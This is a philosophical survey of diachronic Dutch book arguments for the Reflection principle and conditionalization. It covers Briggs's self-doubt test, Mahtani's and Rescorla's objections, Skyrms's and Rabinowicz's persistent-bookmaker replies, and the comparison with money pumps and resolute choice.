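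Briggs says that people who are nearly certain they will conditionalize should come close to obeying Reflection. This can fail for particular credences. The party guest is 90 per cent sure that nothing will go wrong, but if they become 0.99 confident that they can fly, the punch is almost certainly to blame, and D is nearly 0.99. Briggs allows for such cases by letting D vary with r. People might trust themselves if they arrive at a credence of 0.45 in a difficult scientific hypothesis, but suspect an error if they arrive at 1. Near-certainty still limits the bookmaker's profit. For each dollar of the prize, he can win at most the person's credence in a mishap, which for the guest is 10 cents.

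The formula does not settle what counts as an error. Briggs imagines an agnostic considering a doctorate at a university whose professors would probably turn them into a theist. If the agnostic thinks the university would ruin their standards of evidence, they should discount the later belief. If they think it would help them recognize evidence they have been missing, they should defer to it. Briggs admits that the account cannot handle an education that would give someone good reason to doubt conditionalization itself.

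### The small-town scientist

Reflection gives the right answer in one supposed counterexample, which Briggs adapts from Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university seems to have strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in this position come to doubt their discoveries after three months, and with good reason. Suppose the scientist is 90 per cent sure that their credence will fall to 0.01. By Reflection, their credence today can be at most 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.11. This may seem too low, because the scientist only expects evidence against the hypothesis and doesn't yet have it.

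Briggs replies that the scientist expects to receive true evidence and to respond to it properly, so Qualified Reflection applies. This seems correct. The poor record of similar discoveries is evidence the scientist already has, and someone who is nearly sure that a sound refutation is coming has little reason to wait for it. Under Reflection, the scientist can still think that their own discovery is an exception, but can't be confident of the hypothesis while also being confident that they will soon have good reason to reject it. Briggs allows that overconfidence may have practical benefits, for instance in a scientific career.

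### Which changes of opinion could be learning

Unlike the scientist, who expects to learn something, the spectator expects to be partly fooled. Simon Huttegger's theorem in *Superconditioning* offers a way to tell such changes apart by checking whether the present credences are a weighted average of the possible later ones. If they are, the change could come from learning, even if the person could not say what they learned.

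An example shows why an average is enough. Suppose someone's credence in rain is 0.4 now and will be either 0.2 or 0.6. Suppose also that a hidden signal is equally likely to read "low" or "high", and that the chance of rain is 0.2 if it reads "low" and 0.6 if it reads "high". Someone who started at 0.4 and conditioned on the signal would also move to either 0.2 or 0.6.

The same weights must work for every proposition at once, and no weights do this for Persi's spectator. Their credence in heads will go from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, as if they were going to see the coin. But they now have credence 0.05 that Persi will report the wrong side, and whichever side he reports, they will be certain that he was right. Their credence that he reported the wrong side will then be 0 in both cases, and a weighted average of zeros can't be 0.05, so no signal could produce the change.

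A change can pass the test and still be unreasonable. Huttegger describes two possible later states of mind, in each of which a person is 90 per cent confident of being in the other. The change passes if the person's present credences are a suitable average of those in the two states, but in either state the person would be badly wrong about which one they were in. Metodiev, Marsman and Waldorp (2025) argue in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* that requiring the expected later credence to equal the present one singles out Bayes's rule as the way to update.

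### Incoherence and self-doubt

If the spectator is right to set n at 0.95, we need to explain why the bookmaker still wins. Van Fraassen's original explanation was that the bettor is incoherent, and some still accept it. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026), for example, presents Reflection as a theorem about what a coherent gambler must believe. Briggs argues that some Dutch books reveal only self-doubt, the suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will be incoherent.

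A person who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, because the two beliefs cannot both be true. But a person who believes *that they hold* both beliefs may be coherent, and may even have good evidence of this from a psychologist. They must still be wrong about something, because either they don't hold both beliefs, or they do and one of them is false.

Briggs borrows a test from the philosopher G. E. Moore for telling these apart. Nobody can coherently suppose that it is both raining and not raining, but anyone can coherently suppose that they have contradictory beliefs. Briggs applies the test to a Dutch book by holding the bets fixed and asking how they would turn out in other possible worlds, including worlds where the person has different credences and would not have made those bets. The bets in a Dutch book lose the person money in every world where the person's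 credences make the bets fair. According to Briggs, a Dutch book reveals incoherence only if the bets lose money in the other worlds too.

The person with credence 0.6 in both rain and no rain fails this test, because exactly one of their two tickets pays no matter what anyone believes. The bets against someone who violates Reflection are different, because they are partly bets on the person's own credences. Let L be the usual loss, d × (r − n), with n below r. We can treat the bookmaker's purchase tomorrow as a plain $1 bet against A, which the bettor sells for 1 − r. The table shows what the bettor would gain or lose from the same bets in different worlds, with approximate amounts for Table Hands in brackets.

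| World | Today's bets only | Today's bets and tomorrow's |
|---|---|---|
| P1(A) is not r, A true | −L (−3 cents) | 1 − r − L (+63 cents) |
| P1(A) is not r, A false | −L (−3 cents) | −r − L (−37 cents) |
| P1(A) = r, A true | −(1 − r) − L (−70 cents) | −L (−3 cents) |
| P1(A) = r, A false | r − L (+30 cents) | −L (−3 cents) |

The bookmaker makes tomorrow's bet only if P1(A) = r, so in practice the bettor always loses L. But suppose the bettor wakes up with a credence other than 1/3, and the bookmaker makes no further bet. Today's bets then lose 3 cents, though the same bets would have won 30 cents in a world where the bettor's credence was 1/3 and the horse lost. Because the bets do not lose in every world, Briggs concludes that violating Reflection is a case of self-doubt.

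Briggs does not consider self-doubt a fault, since people who might be drugged or might forget ought to doubt themselves. A spectator may also decide that Persi is worth hearing despite his effect on them, and should then expect to be somewhat incoherent afterwards.

It is difficult to get a different verdict on conditionalization, because if we replace "P1(A) = r" with "it snows", the same table describes the commuter's bets, including the gains. Briggs avoids this problem by adopting Lewis's assumption that people cannot be mistaken about their evidence, and so considers only worlds where what the person has learned is true. If the commuter wakes to snow, worlds without snow don't count, and vice versa. This leaves only the losses of L, so failing to conditionalize is incoherent on this test.

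### Mahtani's objection

Anna Mahtani objects in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that people's own credences can also be part of their evidence. Suppose the diner might or might not forget the spaghetti, but will know in a year whether their credence that they ate it is 0.1, perhaps because someone will offer them a bet. Worlds where their credence is different are then excluded, as the snowless worlds were for the commuter. The diner loses in every remaining world, so they are incoherent by Briggs's test. But they differ from a merely self-doubting diner only in knowing their own mind better, which can hardly make them incoherent.

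In correspondence with Mahtani, Briggs accepted the verdict, on the view that a coherent person must know for certain that they will conditionalize, and that doing so by luck is not enough. Mahtani replies with an example in which a chess master tells a spectator that one player can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator quickly works through the position and identifies the right player, but isn't quite certain of their reasoning. It would be harsh to call the spectator incoherent. Briggs's reply also undermines the purpose of the test, which was to distinguish people who fail to conditionalize from people who only suspect that they might. Rescorla, who also wants to separate the two Dutch books, finds Mahtani's objection convincing.

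Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes an alternative based on a standard definition of logical consistency. A set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. Similarly, a Dutch book shows incoherence only if the agent loses money under every such interpretation. The two tickets on rain meet this condition because exactly one of them pays out, whatever "rain" means.

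Mahtani illustrates the difference with Delia, who has credence 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She has credence 0.2 that by ten o'clock she will be drunk and have credence 0.9 that they are healthy, but her credence in their healthiness conditional on that is still 0.7. The usual bets cost her 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 pence in the pound. Now suppose her credence does reach 0.9, but "credence" in the bets means half of what it normally means. The sentence "Delia's credence is 0.9" is then false, so her earlier conditional bet is called off, while the ten o'clock bet stands. If kebabs are healthy, she finishes 6 pence ahead. The bets against someone who fails to conditionalize still guarantee a loss when reinterpreted, because the same sentence determines whether the later bet is made and whether the earlier one stands. Mahtani leaves open whether the bookmaker is entitled to know in advance how the person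 would respond to evidence, as he must for those bets to work.

Rescorla objects that people bet on propositions, not on uninterpreted sentences. If "credence" meant something else, Delia would have made a different bet, and its result has no bearing on the one she made. Mahtani also acknowledges that the test has the awkward consequence of making anyone less than certain of the sentence "there are at least two things" incoherent, not just badly deluded, because the sentence contains only logical vocabulary.

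### What the bettor and the bookmaker know

Rescorla prefers to compare how the two Dutch books fare when people make mistakes. Suppose the commuter and the bookmaker come to believe the same thing about whether it snowed, but may both be wrong. The commuter can then profit from Lewis's bets, because the morning's bet on a late train stands even if it never snowed. But the bookmaker can prevent this by making the morning's bet refundable if there was no snow, and offering it whatever they believe. A commuter who is certain it didn't snow will accept, since they expect their money back. The commuter now loses 10 cents in every case.

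Reflection has no such fix. Rescorla shows that people who obey the probability axioms and conditionalize are safe from every scheme of this kind, even if they violate Reflection. Suppose the bettor on Table Hands becomes certain that their credence in a win is 1/3, and conditionalizes on that. Their credence in a win is then 1/4, so they value the defeat bet at 3/4 and refuse to sell it for 2/3.

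This bettor avoids the trap only because they are certain of something false about their own mind. Rescorla grants that this kind of learning is unusual, and that the argument for Reflection may work against people who rule out any chance of such a mistake, though he doubts that any such people exist.

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, ask how long this kind of ignorance can last. Suppose someone knows that if a fair coin lands heads, they will be certain of it tomorrow, but that if it lands tails, their credence in heads will stay at 0.5. Their expected later credence in heads is 0.75, although their present credence is 0.5. The bookmaker can make 50 cents from them however the coin lands. Today he buys from them, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Tomorrow he asks their price for such a ticket. If they say $1, the coin landed heads and he collects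 on his ticket. If they say 50 cents, it landed tails and he sells them two worthless tickets at that price.

The person could avoid the loss by reasoning that they would ask 50 cents only if the coin had landed tails. Someone who knows their own credence and still doesn't infer that the coin landed tails loses money in every version of the scheme that Zollman and Dorst consider. Someone who discovers their credence only by naming a price can make the inference in time, but their credence in heads then becomes 0 and they no longer violate Reflection. If people reliably act on their credences, and know that they do, this sort of violation either disappears once their actions reveal their credences or leaves them open to exploitation.

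The one exception is that a bookmaker who must fix all his bets in advance, whatever the person says or does, cannot exploit someone who doesn't know their own credence. This person would also be happy to leave any decision to their later self, who will either know that the coin landed heads or have the same credence as today. So people can trust their later judgement for every practical purpose and still violate Reflection.

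Zollman and Dorst suggest that lasting violations need some noise between belief and action. A person who takes an even bet on rain might have credence 0.5 in rain, or might have credence 0.4 and have chosen a little erratically, and can't tell which from the choice alone. But a bookmaker could not be sure how such a person would respond to his offers, and it is unclear what would count as a sure loss for them.

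## The bettor whose plan is known and the comparison with money pumps

Losing money to someone who knows more does not make a bettor irrational. So a Dutch book can count against a bettor's credences only if the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor, which means the bettor must also know the bookmaker's plan. Isaac Levi, and later Maher, objected that a bettor who knows the plan will refuse the first bets.

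### The foresight objection

Maher works through the objection for his drinker, who expects ten drinks to make them wrongly certain that they can drive safely. Suppose the drinker thinks there is an even chance that they will have ten drinks tonight. The bookmaker offers a bet that wins 2 units if they have the drinks and can't drive safely, loses 2 if they have the drinks and can, and loses 1 if they don't have the drinks. Taken alone, this bet has an expected value of 1/2. If the drinker gets drunk, the bookmaker offers a second bet, which wins 1 if they can drive safely and loses 3 if they can't. The drunk drinker accepts it, and the two bets together lose 1 unit in every case. But a drinker who expects the second bet will value the first at −1 and decline it.

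Maher compares the second bet to a tax. Someone with credence 1/2 in rain may turn down an even bet on rain if they must pay tax on winnings and can't deduct losses. They can refuse and still have credence 1/2, because the tax makes the odds worse than even.

Maher also considers two ways to repair the Dutch book. One supposes that the drinker isn't certain the second bet is coming. The drinker may then accept the first bet and end up losing, but they have taken a risk rather than accepted a sure loss. The other says that rational people never expect to make choices they now consider mistaken. Maher replies that people who might be drugged can reasonably expect to make such choices, and that this repair assumes what the bets were meant to prove.

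### The bookmaker who comes back

Skyrms (1993) replies in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* by asking why the bookmaker should go home if the bettor refuses today's bets. He swaps the usual names, calling the exploiter a "cunning bettor" who announces his plan in advance, but the transactions are the same.

Skyrms's argument concerns conditionalization, so it applies to the commuter who plans to have too low a credence in a late train if it snows. Suppose the commuter refuses both of tonight's bets. If it snows, the bookmaker comes anyway and offers 60 cents for a $1 bet on a late train, and the commuter sells, because by then the price seems fair. Tonight the commuter thinks that this bet will be worth 80 cents if it snows, so they expect to lose 20 cents in that case. Since their credence in snow is 0.5, their expected loss is 10 cents. Accepting all the bets would also cost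 them 10 cents. If the bookmaker adds a small bonus to every bet, accepting them all becomes the better choice. Skyrms concludes that "seeing it coming" doesn't help.

The bookmaker's threat to return would be empty if he expected to lose money by carrying it out, but Skyrms shows that he doesn't. Suppose that tonight the bookmaker has the same credences as the commuter, but that he updates by conditionalizing. If it snows, his credence in a late train will be 0.8, and he will be happy to pay 60 cents for a bet he values at 80 cents.

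Skyrms does not think this makes coherence a requirement whatever the consequences. He considers Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to convince him that he can sail safely. Ulysses could make this change of mind count as conditionalizing by becoming certain now that, if he hears the song, sailing will be safe. Skyrms says his argument does not imply that Ulysses should do this, although Reflection would require much the same of him.

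### Rabinowicz's example

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, notes that van Fraassen never says the bookmaker will come back, and shows that Skyrms's reply also works for Reflection if the bookmaker does. His example, adapted from Christensen, could concern a bettor who fears that brainwashing will make them too sceptical about A. Let E be the proposition that P1(A) is at most 1/2. The bettor's credence in E is 1/5, and their credence in A given E is 3/4, although Reflection allows at most 1/2. The bookmaker proposes three bets.

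- Today, the bettor pays 1 unit for a bet that pays 5 if E is true.
- Today, the bettor pays 15 for a bet that pays 20 if E and A are both true, with a refund if E is false.
- Tomorrow, if E is true, the bookmaker pays the bettor 10 for a bet that pays him 20 if A is true.

The first two bets are fair by the bettor's credences today. The third will be fair or better by the bettor's credences tomorrow, since the bettor will then have a credence of at most 1/2 that they will have to pay out.

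| What happens | Bet on E | Conditional bet on A | Bet sold tomorrow | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E true, A true | +4 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| E true, A false | +4 | −15 | +10 | −1 |
| E false | −1 | 0 (refund) | No offer | −1 |

The loss agrees with the general formula, since 1/5 × (3/4 − 1/2) × 20 = 1.

Suppose the bookmaker adds a bonus of 0.1 units for each bet the bettor accepts, and announces that if E is true he will make tomorrow's offer whatever the bettor does today. The next table gives the expected value of each course of action, calculated from the bettor's credences today.

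| | Sells tomorrow if E is true | Refuses to sell tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts today's two bets | −0.78 | +0.20 |
| Refuses today's two bets | −0.98 | 0 |

In both columns, accepting today's bets is better by 0.20, or two bonuses. The bettor doesn't have to predict what they will do tomorrow. Rabinowicz (2014) explains in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that the bettor need only believe that today's choice will affect neither tomorrow's offer nor their response to it.

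If the bettor accepts everything, they are certain to lose, by 0.7 units if E is true and 0.8 if it is false. If they refuse today's bets but sell tomorrow, they expect to lose on average but are not certain to. By today's credences, they have an 80 per cent chance of breaking even, a 15 per cent chance of losing 9.9 units and a 5 per cent chance of gaining 10.1. Today's bets work like insurance against tomorrow's sale, so a bettor who dislikes risk has even more reason to accept them.

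Obeying Reflection would not protect this bettor from the bad trade. If they lowered their credence in A given E to 1/2, the bookmaker could no longer sell them the conditional bet for 15, and the sure loss would disappear. But if E were true, the bettor would still sell the bookmaker a bet for 10 tomorrow. If their fear of brainwashing was well founded, that bet is worth 15, and the only difference is that they would no longer foresee the loss.

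### A money pump with the same defence and the same reply

A money pump is a series of trades, each attractive when offered, that leaves a person with cyclical preferences back where they started but with less money. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes about a Mr S. who has cyclical preferences among academic posts.

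Cyclical preferences can arise naturally. Suppose a traveller compares holidays by weather, food and scenery, and prefers whichever of two holidays is better on at least two of the three. The coast has the best weather, followed by the lake, then the mountains. The lake has the best food, followed by the mountains, then the coast. The mountains have the best scenery, followed by the coast, then the lake. The traveller therefore prefers the coast to the lake, the lake to the mountains, and the mountains to the coast.

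The standard pump, as *Money-Pump Arguments* describes it, takes three trades. A traveller who has booked a holiday on the coast pays a travel agent $1 to switch to the mountains, $1 to switch to the lake and $1 to switch back to the coast. The traveller has then paid $3 for the holiday they already had.

A traveller who knows the agent's plan can avoid this by backward induction, working out the last choice first and reasoning back to the present. They know that if they reach the lake, they will pay to return to the coast. Switching from the mountains to the lake would therefore leave them at the coast and $3 poorer, so they will stay in the mountains. The first switch then gets them a holiday they prefer for $1, so they make it and stop.

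Rabinowicz again replies with a persistent exploiter. The agent now visits three times and repeats any offer that the traveller refuses. On the last visit, the traveller will accept any switch offered, because they prefer it and no more offers will follow. On the second visit, a traveller who has already switched once will get the coast by switching or the lake by waiting, so they switch. One who hasn't switched yet will get the lake by switching or the mountains by waiting, so they switch too. On the first visit, the traveller can therefore foresee that switching leads to the coast after three payments, while refusing leads to the lake after two. They prefer the coast even at the extra dollar, so they switch every time and knowingly lose $3.

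Critics of backward induction ask why people should still trust their own rationality at points they could reach only by choosing irrationally. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* presents a money pump in which people need this trust only at points they can reach by choosing rationally. The bets in van Fraassen's Dutch book don't require any such trust, because accepting today's bets is better whatever the bettor expects to do tomorrow.

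### Conflict at one time and between two times

The money pump exploits preferences that are already cyclical before the first trade and that the traveller expects to keep. The bets against Reflection exploit a disagreement the bettor foresees between their credences at two times. The bettor's credences may obey the probability axioms both today and tomorrow, and by Briggs's test the bets reveal only self-doubt. Rabinowicz acknowledges that this difference weakens the analogy, because expecting one's judgement to deteriorate might justify violating Reflection but doesn't justify cyclical preferences.

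A money pump that works on two people is a closer parallel to the Reflection bets. Suppose a wife prefers the mountains to the coast and the coast to the lake, while her husband prefers the lake to the mountains. If they have booked the coast, she will pay to switch to the mountains, he will pay to switch to the lake, and she will pay to switch back. Like Christensen's couple, they lose money from their joint account although neither person's attitudes are incoherent.

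Levi thinks cyclical preferences are irrational because they prevent a rational choice when all three holidays are available at once, not because of the pump. Whichever one the traveller considers, they prefer another. Rabinowicz replies that the traveller might think all three equally worth choosing when they are all available, despite having a preference between any two. He calls such cycles benign. The pump works on them too, because the traveller never has to choose from all three at once.

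### Deciding piecemeal

In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rabinowicz argues that all these schemes work only on people who decide about each offer separately. A bettor or traveller who could settle the whole series in one decision would not accept every offer, because refusing them all would leave them better off whatever happened. Likewise, someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would not buy the two tickets as a package. Rabinowicz therefore thinks the arguments support only the conditional advice to satisfy these principles if one is going to decide piecemeal. He does not think they show that rationality requires the principles, and he considers it unreasonable to obey Reflection just to avoid such losses when one has good grounds for violating it.

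On this view, arguments from bets at different times are stronger than arguments from simultaneous bets. People can easily consider simultaneous offers together, but they often can't make tomorrow's decisions today.

In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, Levi (2002) takes the opposite view, that only arguments from simultaneous bets are valid. The person who buys both tickets on rain could have refused both, and so chose a worse option than one they had. But if the bookmaker is persistent, the brainwashed bettor never has the option of refusing everything. Today they can only predict what they will do tomorrow, and they correctly predict that they will sell. They must therefore choose between −0.78 and −0.98, and they choose the better of the two. Levi regards the loss as a tax on having certain attitudes, and says that changing one's preferences to avoid it would be like sour grapes.

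Rabinowicz grants that the bettor in his example lacks this option, but asks us to imagine one who has it and doesn't use it, deciding about each offer as it comes instead of settling today what to do tomorrow. This bettor can refuse every offer, just as the person with incoherent credences about rain can refuse both tickets. Levi later answers that people who ignore options they know they have are irrational for that reason alone, whether or not the ignored options are better. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, since nearly every choice has more elaborate versions that nobody stops to consider.

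Rabinowicz seems right that ignoring some options is normal, but Levi does identify a fault in the imagined bettor that has nothing to do with Reflection. Another bettor with the same credences could decide today to accept the first two bets and refuse the third, and would expect to gain 0.20. The two bettors differ only in how they use their control over tomorrow's choice. A bettor without that control can't be at fault for failing to use it.

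### Binding the later choice

Edward McClennen recommends resolute choice, which means adopting the best plan at the outset and sticking to it. The best plan for the bettor who fears brainwashing, by today's credences, is to accept today's bets and refuse tomorrow's. Rabinowicz points out that McClennen himself might prefer a compromise between the bettor's earlier and later selves. Today's self likes the conditional bet and dislikes tomorrow's sale, while tomorrow's self will think the reverse. Both like the bet on E, so they might agree to take only that one.

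Rabinowicz considers this kind of self-control desirable, but doesn't think that rationality requires it. People have it in varying degrees, and it tends to weaken over time. It is also likely to fail when a bettor most needs it, because after the brainwashing they will see tomorrow's offer as a good deal and the resolution to refuse it as a mistake. They would do better to make the sale impossible, perhaps by giving their money to a friend with instructions not to release it for bets on A. But the friend might also block a good bet if the brainwashing never happens.

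Such precautions are not always possible. The party guest may hear about the punch only after drinking it, when there is no time to arrange anything. Talbott's diner has a year to prepare, but will have forgotten the reason for any resolution they make tonight. A note telling them not to sell bets on tonight's spaghetti would change their later credence, as Talbott's videotape would, rather than keep a diner who still had that credence from selling the bets.

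Rabinowicz suggests that people should choose the best plan among those they expect to carry out if they adopt them. A bettor who can rely on the friend should accept today's bets and have the friend prevent tomorrow's sale. A bettor who cannot prevent the sale should still accept today's bets, knowing that doing so will lead to a loss.
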